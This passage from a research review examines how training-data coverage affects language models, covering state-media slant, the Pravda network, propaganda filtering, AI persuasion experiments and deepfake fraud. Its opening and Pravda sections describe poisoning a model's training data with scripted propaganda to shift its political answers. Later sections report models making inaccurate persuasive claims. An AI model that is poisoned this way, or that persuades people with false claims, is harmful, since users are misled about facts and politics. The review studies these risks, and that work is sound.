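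After training on 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the extra text had no effect. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less, so the scripted wording had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

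This is the study's best evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but the effect is probably smaller in commercial models. The articles came at the end of training, when new text has the most influence, and Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset them. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be mixed with far more Chinese text and spread throughout.

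For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on comparisons between languages. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide which prompt each came from, and asked nine research assistants to pick the more favourable one. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75 percent of the time on questions about China and 53 percent of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

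The widest test covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers. Models answered more favourably about a country's government in the local language than in English, mainly where the press was less free. The pattern did not appear when researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't a general tendency to be positive in those languages. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers in newer models. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same team in Good Authority, shows the pattern for GPT-5.5.

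The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of state media. Where criticizing the government is dangerous, private bloggers will avoid it too, and censors delete criticism from those who don't. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state control, so this objection doesn't undermine their argument, but removing state outlets from the data might not remove the slant. The correlation could also reflect differences in developers' post-training between languages.

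Political slant is hard to measure across languages. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. The models' positions differed between languages, but the size and sometimes the direction of the difference changed with the wording or the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study that found very few differences between five Western European languages. Waight and colleagues would predict roughly that result, since the press in those languages' home countries is comparatively free.

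Waight and colleagues expect a publisher's influence to be strongest when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in the data and spoken mostly in one country. A health ministry could meet these conditions just as a propaganda ministry could, and a smaller study of official vaccine schedules was consistent with this, so a dominant publisher may also make a model more accurate.

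### The Pravda network

All of this can happen without a government having chatbots in mind, and the researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of past attempts to influence chatbots. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

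The case for this is circumstantial. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, which is odd for an operation that publishes so much. But a contractor paid per article would also produce pages that few people read. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

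The number of articles the network publishes is a poor measure of its effect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3.6 million articles that the network published in 2024. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites this count and then states that developers' training data includes the articles. The count doesn't show that, because a model can learn from a page only if a crawler saves it and it survives filtering.

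DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, checked the first of these steps. Common Crawl had archived 37 pages from the network's English site by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single monthly release contained all 40,000, they would make up about one English page in 20,000. But they could be most of what a crawler finds on an obscure claim.

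Such searches can easily go wrong. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports a much larger count, nearly 2 million documents for 2024 alone, using a list of 306 web domains. But the count begins in 2013, and a third of the documents were in Slovak. The list may have included legitimate news sites with *Pravda* in their names, such as the Slovak daily *Pravda* and Ukraine's *Ukrainska Pravda*. Brandizzi classified only 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

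DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from the Pravda pages, because it used Llama 3.1, whose training data ended in December 2023. Instead, it tested older material by giving the model the opening of an article. The model completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab takes this to mean that archived pages don't always reach training. That is true, but models rarely reproduce text that appears only a few times in their training data, so these pages may still have been included.

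### Repetition in chatbots' answers

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 percent and gave no real response in the rest.

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all of its prompts or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and included in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each in two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false Kremlin claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four did both. Gemini repeated the most false claims, while nearly all the Pravda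 citations came from Copilot.

Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is not deliberate manipulation but a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. Their evidence fits that explanation well but doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish on exactly those subjects. Lawfare argues that both processes occur.

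All 13 questions were also in English, where voids should be rarest. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* reports that the network has expanded into minority languages and that 922 entries in Russian Wikipedia and 580 in Ukrainian Wikipedia refer to its sites. The 5 percent rate in English is therefore weak evidence that the rate is also low in a language with only a few hundred thousand pages.

### Filtering propaganda out

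Some developers try to remove such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde. The developers first blocked web domains on lists of disinformation sites, including the Pravda network and Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted it into 200 clusters of documents with similar vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

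The second step is crude because it clusters documents by subject, regardless of whether they are honest. It would also remove exiled Russian journalists' reports on the war, histories of the siege of Leningrad and advice for gay teenagers. The model may therefore have less information about these subjects in Russian, and using a search tool to fill the gap could bring the propaganda back. The benchmarks Bergmanis and colleagues used cover grammar, reading, general knowledge and translation, so they don't measure whether the filter changed the model's answers to political questions.

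Blocking domains is more precise but misses copies on other sites, which were most of the matches in the Chinese data. It can also remove a large share of a small language's text. Deleting all state media would remove more than a sixth of Uyghur pages and about a fifteenth of Māori pages, including Māori public broadcasting. Developers often repeat text in small languages to make up for its scarcity. Bergmanis and colleagues, for example, repeated it up to 2.5 times. Repetition leaves each publisher's share of the language's text unchanged but gives the model more chances to memorize the dominant publisher's phrases.

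### From repetition to belief

These studies didn't measure whether readers believed what the models wrote. Waight and colleagues worry that a chatbot makes official rhetoric seem objective by hiding its source. They may be right, but people who have lived with official media for decades may recognize its phrases and discount them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites a 19-country experiment in which Chinese state media improved foreigners' views of China's political system, but those participants saw the media itself rather than a chatbot's version of it.

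Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who speak both Turkmen and English and randomly assigning them to ask a chatbot about the government in one language or the other. They would then compare these people's views of the government with those of people who had asked about something else. They would also need to record whether participants trusted the answers, since a more favourable answer could persuade fewer people if it sounded like state television news.

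## Whether better coverage changes more minds

A chatbot that repeats a ministry's phrases may still fail to convince anyone. Many experiments measure how much a conversation with AI changes people's opinions, but none of the studies cited here also counts how often the topic appeared in the model's training data. Any link between coverage and belief change can therefore only be inferred from other comparisons, such as larger and smaller models, true and false claims, or old and recent events.

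### What made chatbots more persuasive

The broadest evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, adults in the UK discussed political statements with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. The statements covered 707 issues in areas such as healthcare, immigration and national security. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, though this may count some people more than once.

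Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than when participants read a 200-word message it had written. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

The researchers varied several things that might make a model more persuasive. The table shows how many points each one added to the persuasion effect on the 100-point scale.

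| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalizing the arguments | 0.43 |

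Computing power depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so the 1.59-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of more text, let alone more text about a particular issue. The researchers found a similar gain, 1.83 points, among open models that had all received the same post-training, but no reliable link between computing power and persuasion among models that their developers had post-trained in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both are probably much larger.

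The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between them to post-training. If they are right, a change in post-training added more than the 3.19 points they estimate would come from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also trained the newer version on more recent text.

The researchers' own post-training gives a clearer test. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose which one to send. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which is presumably the source of the study's headline figure of 51 percent. The small model then matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

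This supports the adaptation view, but the method is a form of best-of-N, described earlier, so it gave the chatbot no new facts. It still depended on what the chatbot had learned in pretraining. Commercial models gained less, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may vary less, leaving the program fewer distinct replies to choose from.

Personalization mattered little. The researchers told some models what participants thought and why, and trained others on details such as age and party, but no method added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and that interaction had no clear benefit. The interaction result conflicts with GPT-4o's 41 percent advantage in conversation.

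### Facts, true and false

The prompt asking for facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points from a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two other prompts did worse than the basic one. One told the model to appeal to the participant's moral values, and the other told it to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and sharing experiences.

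Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The average correlation was 0.76, though the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. The number of claims explained an estimated 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among models post-trained by their developers.

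A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. With the facts prompt, 62 percent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. The reward model lowered accuracy by about two points in the open models. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by almost five points but did not make those models significantly more persuasive.

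The facts prompt lowered the percentage of claims that were accurate but increased the number of both true and false claims. With it, that version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, so roughly 16 were accurate and 10 were not. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, of which at most eight were accurate and about two were not. Either the additional true claims or the additional false ones could have changed people's minds.

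All three views can explain this. On the coverage view, a model must have learned many facts to make so many claims, and among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. On the adaptation view, one can reply that a short instruction more than doubled the number of claims without changing what the model had learned. The audience view explains why the false claims did not undo the persuasive effect, since participants usually couldn't tell they were false.

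To test whether false claims make a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. The model was no more persuasive than it was with the ordinary facts prompt. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment barely tested the effect of false claims. Across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

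The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The gap between those figures may not mean much with only 13 groups, but accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with persuasion within conversations.

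*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots can also persuade people of things that are probably false. This weakens the argument that models persuade best where their training data is most informative. A model with little material on a subject can invent some, and the earlier evidence on long-tail knowledge suggests that it often will.

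### Short messages and human rivals

Knowledge seems to matter less in a short message than in a longer conversation, where a model has more room to use what it knows. Bocconi University describes a March 2025 study in which Paul Röttger and colleagues had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on American policy issues. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Among nearly 26,000 American participants, a single AI message moved opinions by an average of 5.77 points, about as much as a human one.

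Larger models were slightly more persuasive, mainly because small ones sometimes wrote incoherent or off-topic messages. When the researchers allowed for this, the link between size and persuasion disappeared. They estimated that increasing a model from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would add less than one point.

This suggests that a model needs enough coverage of an issue to write a sensible argument but gains little from more. However, the study tested only prominent issues, such as immigration and healthcare, and even a small model was probably trained on thousands of arguments about them. A small model might have much more trouble with an obscure issue, such as a dispute over fishing rights in one Norwegian fjord, and the study couldn't have detected that.

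Earlier studies comparing AI with human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Overall, the difference between the AI and human averages was 2% of the standard deviation of individual scores (Hedges' *g* = 0.02). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point.

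The estimates behind that average varied widely, and about 76 percent of the spread came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. No single factor explained the spread, but the AI model used, the subject area and the type of conversation together accounted for 82 percent of the differences between studies. A statistical model with several factors can easily fit 12 estimates by chance, and Hölbling and colleagues treat these analyses as exploratory. They also grouped subjects into broad areas such as politics and health, without measuring how much of a model's training data covered each one.

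Their search ended in May 2025, and many of the models in those studies belonged to the GPT-3 family. The results from 2026 are clearer. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The advantage seems to come from speed. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it, although its knowledge was unchanged.

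*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven commercial models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, an AI conversation raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points but took far less of the viewer's time.

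Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and Grok was the least. All four developers presumably trained their models on much of the same public web text, so post-training is a more likely cause of the ranking than coverage. Chen and colleagues tested only immigration and the minimum wage, two of the most heavily discussed issues in American politics, so they could not have detected a model that was less persuasive on rarely discussed topics.

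The facts prompt that had helped in the 2025 *Science* experiments reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points in another experiment. With the same prompt, Claude, Gemini and Grok gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points, differences small enough to be chance. More information therefore doesn't make every model more persuasive, even on a subject it knows well.

### Familiar issues

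Experiments that compare familiar and unfamiliar issues come closer to testing the effect of coverage. As described earlier, AI's lead over human persuaders in 2026 was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue. The lead could have been larger because the AI did better or because the humans did worse. The comparison was also between participants with different levels of knowledge, while the model's knowledge of each issue stayed the same.

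The lead varied more between issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten that Hackenburg and colleagues used. But the debaters chose these issues because they expected to argue them well, so the range partly reflects how good they were at arguing each one.

The 707 issues from the 2025 experiments would allow a better test. Researchers could count how often each issue appears in an open training dataset and check whether GPT-4o was more persuasive on the issues that appear more often. The 56,283 conversations that trained the reward model average about 80 per issue. If changes in ratings had a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error for a single issue would be more than 5 points. Comparing the better-covered half of the issues with the other half would reduce the margin of error to about 0.4 points, before allowing for other differences between the issues.

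Those other differences make the effect of coverage hard to isolate. People have heard more about issues that appear often on the web, and may have firmer opinions on them. The effects of coverage and familiarity could then cancel out, as in the earlier example of faked film stars. Researchers could avoid this by inventing a policy that participants could not have heard of. They could add many documents about it to one model's training data and few to another's, then have both models discuss it with the participants.

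### Events too recent for the training data

News events provide a natural version of this test, because a model's pretraining contains nothing about what happened last week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were Americans who suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk one. Some discussed their theory with a Gemini model that tried to talk them out of it. Others read a list of 15 facts about the event or chatted with the model about cats and dogs.

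| Measure, compared with the chat about pets | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 (not significant) | +5.1 |

The conversations clearly worked, and in the two experiments they reduced people's belief in their own theories by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. Hardly anything was known about the man who shot at Trump, while investigators had released more about Kirk's killer, yet the reductions were almost the same size. This counts against the simple view that better coverage makes a model more persuasive. But the experiments used different versions of Gemini, and the newer one may have been more persuasive in general.

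The model argued differently when it had less information. It relied less on facts and reasoning in the Trump experiment than in conversations about old conspiracy theories, by 9.7 percentage points. It more often pointed out how little anyone knew, asked questions, or told people to rely on credible sources. These tactics require no knowledge of the event. They are suited to weakening a belief and would be less useful for establishing a new one. This may be why trust in the official account rose only after Kirk's death, when that account was more complete.

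Another reason for the effect, Costello and colleagues suggest, is that the participants' theories were new and not yet firmly held. People who believed them also had little evidence to cite. Thin coverage of an event affects both sides of an argument, and it may hinder the model less than it hinders the person defending a rumour.

Missing knowledge still caused obvious failures. In 34 conversations, Gemini told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data didn't cover the murder. Excluding these conversations barely changed the immediate results, but a model that denies a widely reported killing will not convince many people. A search tool would probably have prevented the mistake.

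The experiment didn't include conversations about old theories under the same conditions, so it can't show how much the lack of coverage reduced persuasion. It does show that a model can change beliefs about an event missing from its pretraining data.

### Elections in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people how they would vote before and after a chatbot argued for one of two candidates. The table gives the increase in intended votes for each candidate when the chatbot argued for that candidate rather than the rival.

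| Election | Candidate | Increase in intended votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Web data surely contains more about Harris and Trump than about Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, but the persuasive effects were smallest in the United States. This is the opposite of what we would expect if only coverage mattered. As noted earlier, entrenched loyalties may explain the small American effects, so the result doesn't show that thin coverage makes models more persuasive.

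Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. Vargiu and Nai report that, across the countries, chatbots were less accurate when arguing for right-leaning candidates. If accurate knowledge drove persuasion, Poilievre's chatbot should have done worse than Carney's, but it did about as well.

Facts of some kind did help the chatbot win intended votes for Poilievre. When Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence, his intended votes rose by 2.5 percentage points over the conversation, compared with 7.2 points without that instruction. The same instruction made no significant difference to intended votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. The instruction's effect may therefore depend on the candidate, or on what voters already know about him, though the Polish estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

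### Spanish, English and donations

*Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) compares languages more directly. Bilingual writers produced two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with help from an assistant based on Llama 3.1. Some used the Spanish assistant first and others the English one. Other people wrote advertisements without AI, and models wrote some alone. Readers then received £1.50 and decided how much of it to give to the charity.

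Some models were trained on very little Spanish, even though it is a major language. According to a figure cited by Biswas and colleagues, Spanish made up 0.11 percent of the training data of Llama 2, an earlier model in the same family. They also cite tests in which the smallest Llama 2 model used only three of 100 Spanish words correctly in context.

Writers seemed to notice a difference between the assistants. Those who began with Spanish relied less on the English assistant afterwards, even though its English was no worse as a result. Readers donated about the same amount however the writers had worked, though there was some evidence that advertisements by people working alone raised less money.

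This is weak evidence that thinner coverage of Spanish did not make the model less persuasive. Donations hardly depended on the advertisement, perhaps because most readers already had an opinion of such a famous charity. If a good advertisement raises little more than a poor one, the experiment can't reveal a difference between languages. Spanish also has far more web text than Tagalog or Dzongkha, so the result may not apply to them. Donors in the two languages tested may also differ in generosity.

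Readers' beliefs about who wrote an advertisement mattered more. They couldn't reliably tell which advertisements AI had written, but Spanish-speaking women who thought they were reading AI text gave substantially less and were much more likely to give nothing. Differences in other groups were in the same direction but small and not statistically significant. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so women who disliked an advertisement may have decided for that reason that AI wrote it.

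In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told some of 403 Americans that a chatbot was American and the rest that it was Chinese, although everyone talked to GPT-4o. People who thought it was Chinese began with less trust in its intentions but changed their minds just as much. A model that has absorbed a foreign government's account of events might therefore persuade people even if they know which country it comes from. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning of political bias did reduce persuasion, so people may need to hear that a model is biased before they resist its arguments.

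### Writing as a Democrat or a Republican

American political language is plentiful on the web, so the coverage view would predict that a model can imitate a political party well, much as an image model can draw a celebrity. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an imitation persuades in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They had GPT-4 write messages for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. For some messages, GPT-4 took the role of a Democrat or Republican, using the party's language and beliefs without naming it. For others, it had no role. Professional political consultants wrote another set.

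The 4,955 participants were all Democrats or Republicans. GPT-4's messages were not clearly more persuasive when written in the style of the reader's own party than when written in its ordinary style. The party style was about 1.2 points more persuasive when arguing for a position and about 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against one, and both differences could be chance. Overall, it also did not matter whether the style matched the reader's party or the opposing one. But in two of the six cases, a matching style added 4.3 points to messages claiming that elections are rigged and 3.7 points to messages against vaccine mandates.

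Readers identified the intended party only 46 percent of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been inaccurate about what party members believe, or that post-training may have pushed it towards a single stereotyped version of each party. The messages were also designed to leave out the most obvious clues, such as party leaders and slogans, which presumably made the party harder to identify.

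The messages still persuaded people. With no assigned role, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one. So a model can change opinions through text without recognizably imitating anyone. Imitating a named politician might work differently, because supporters may accept a position simply because the politician holds it. None of the studies cited here measured how a model writing as a particular politician affects belief.

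### From opinions to actions

Even if better coverage gives a model more facts, those facts may change only what people say they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbot versions that participants said taught them more also tended to change their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation for behaviour was −0.16, indistinguishable from zero. A prompt asking for information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to act, for example by signing a petition.

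Facts about what an action will achieve may work better. In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 explained how donations to Save the Children turn into results. Participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give. Talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers whose firm had worked for the charity for years. Save the Children is well known and has published a lot about its work, so a model might do worse for a small local charity unless someone supplied figures on what that charity achieves. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

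Changes in opinion also fade. When the researchers recontacted participants from the earlier experiments five to ten months later, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The setting of a conversation can affect persuasion more than the model's knowledge of the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared two ways of arguing about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In a survey, a single open conversation would have changed an estimated 21 percent of votes on a proposal. A chatbot also tried to influence people covertly over eight weeks, raising the subject when their conversations allowed it. The estimated change was 1 percentage point (uncertainty range −1.6 to 3.7). Both methods covered the same topic, so its coverage in the training data can hardly explain the gap. People in the survey had agreed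 to spend several minutes on the subject, whereas the covert chatbot had to fit its arguments into conversations about something else.

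## What this means for deception aimed at particular people

A fraudster can succeed by getting someone to make a single bank transfer, without changing their politics, and can choose both whom to imitate and whom to deceive. *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) is by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. For each incident, researchers for the report separately recorded whose likeness was used and who was harmed (Voronoi, 2026).

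How much the training data covers a person affects how well a model can imitate them from their name alone. For the target of the deception, coverage of their language or dialect matters more, because it affects whether a message sounds as if it came from someone they would trust. The training data needn't contain anything about the target individually, because a fraudster can look up details such as their employer and put them in the prompt.

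### Who loses money

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all losses reported to the center that year. The averages below are losses divided by complaints.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
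|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,000 |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $40,000 |

(In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.)

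Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the losses. The FBI describes fake investment clubs that use AI-made videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures. Attorneys general in three US states have warned of similar scams on Meta's platforms, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Social Media Investment Scams in the US* (2026). But criminals also use AI to hold thousands of differently worded chats with potential victims, so we can't attribute all of the $632 million to imitation.

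People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints and reported 39 percent of the losses. Older people often have more savings to lose, so this doesn't necessarily mean AI fools them more easily.

These totals depend on whether victims think AI was involved. The FBI notes that Americans reported more than $8 billion in investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realize how much scammers use AI. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show it, because much of the other fraud may not have used AI. Some victims may also blame AI when scammers didn't use it. A grandfather who hears someone crying on a bad line can't easily tell a cloned voice from an actor.

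### Why fraudsters imitate famous people

The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection built largely from news reports, lists scams and impersonation among its recurring categories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined the database's cases in which nobody could identify who had built or used the AI. These included 44 scams. Almost all of the scams used deepfakes, many of prominent people. Resemble AI's *Q3 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) classes 48.7 percent of that quarter's incidents as aimed at celebrities and public figures. The actor Will Smith had the most, with 24.

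Some of the losses are large. TechRound describes a British widow who lost £500,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa, and a Florida couple who lost $45,000 to a fake Elon Musk.

Fraudsters would probably impersonate famous people even if models couldn't draw them best, so this is only weak evidence for the coverage view. An investment tip from a village pharmacist would mean nothing to strangers, whereas millions of people already associate Musk with getting rich, and one fake video of him can be used on every victim. A fraudster can also start from hours of genuine footage, so it matters less whether a model learned the person's face in pretraining.

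The choice of famous targets also suggests that a person's usefulness to a deceiver matters more than how well training data covers them. TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans* describes 156 incidents over two years that involved serving American officials. Three people accounted for 74 percent of them, and Donald Trump alone for more than half. Cabinet members and state governors presumably also appear in far more captioned photographs than the few hundred that early image models needed to begin producing a likeness. Models could probably imitate most of them well, but few of their names would attract as much attention.

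Fraudsters also imitate people who are only moderately well known. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) describes scammers who used commercial video and voice tools to fake product promotions by several women who post videos online. The women's channels supplied plenty of footage.

News coverage exaggerates the share of incidents that involve famous people. Resemble AI's researchers took their 1,567 incidents for 2025 from the media, and journalists are more likely to write about a fake of Taylor Swift than a fake of someone unknown. Incident counts also depend on where people look. In early 2026, an editor at the AI Incident Database deliberately searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases it had missed, so a rise in Balkan incidents in the database would not mean that such incidents had become more common. The database warns readers not to treat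 its groupings as measures of how often a harm occurs.

Loss figures drawn from news reports are even less reliable. More than 80 percent of the incidents that Resemble AI collected had no published loss figure. Its *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* puts total fraud losses at $1.28 billion but consumer losses alone at $1.34 billion, over half of which comes from a single $700 million incident. The FBI's figures are a better guide to who loses money, although they don't record whom the criminals imitated.

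### Imitating a private person to family or colleagues

Relatives may be harder to fool than the strangers who judged voice clones in the experiments described earlier, but a frightened parent has only seconds to decide. TechRound reports that a Florida woman lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice.

The FBI puts 2025 losses from such "distress" calls at just over $5 million, but doesn't make clear whether every case involved AI. That is less than 1 percent of the AI-related losses from investment fraud. Each call requires a recording of one person and the phone number of someone who loves them, which makes the fraud harder to repeat on a large scale, so the smaller losses don't show that clones of private people are less convincing.

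Businesses can lose far more from one deception. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) recounts how an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. That loss is nearly as large as all the AI-related business email losses the FBI recorded in 2025, so a single case can greatly change a yearly total. The AI Incident Database also lists a job applicant who reportedly used altered video to pose as a Tokyo technology executive, Kenbun Yoshii. Yoshii said someone seemed to have misused his public images and career details. Executives like him may be almost unknown to the public, but conferences and company websites provide material for imitating them.

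The best evidence that missing training data gives little protection comes from image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models that users had adapted to draw particular real people and then shared online. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had 34,439 tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads. Of about 2,100 adapted models examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women. Many of the descriptions suggested that the makers intended sexual images.

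The "Celebrity" tag includes some people who are not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. The original image model had probably learned little or nothing about that person's face during pretraining, but the photographs on an ordinary social media account were apparently enough to make up for this.

Fame still affects demand, as 71 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted people from film, television or music. But the study covered only public sites, and someone who adapts a model to depict a classmate or former partner has good reason not to post it there. Hawkins and colleagues also generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their counts measure how available these models are but not how realistic the images look.

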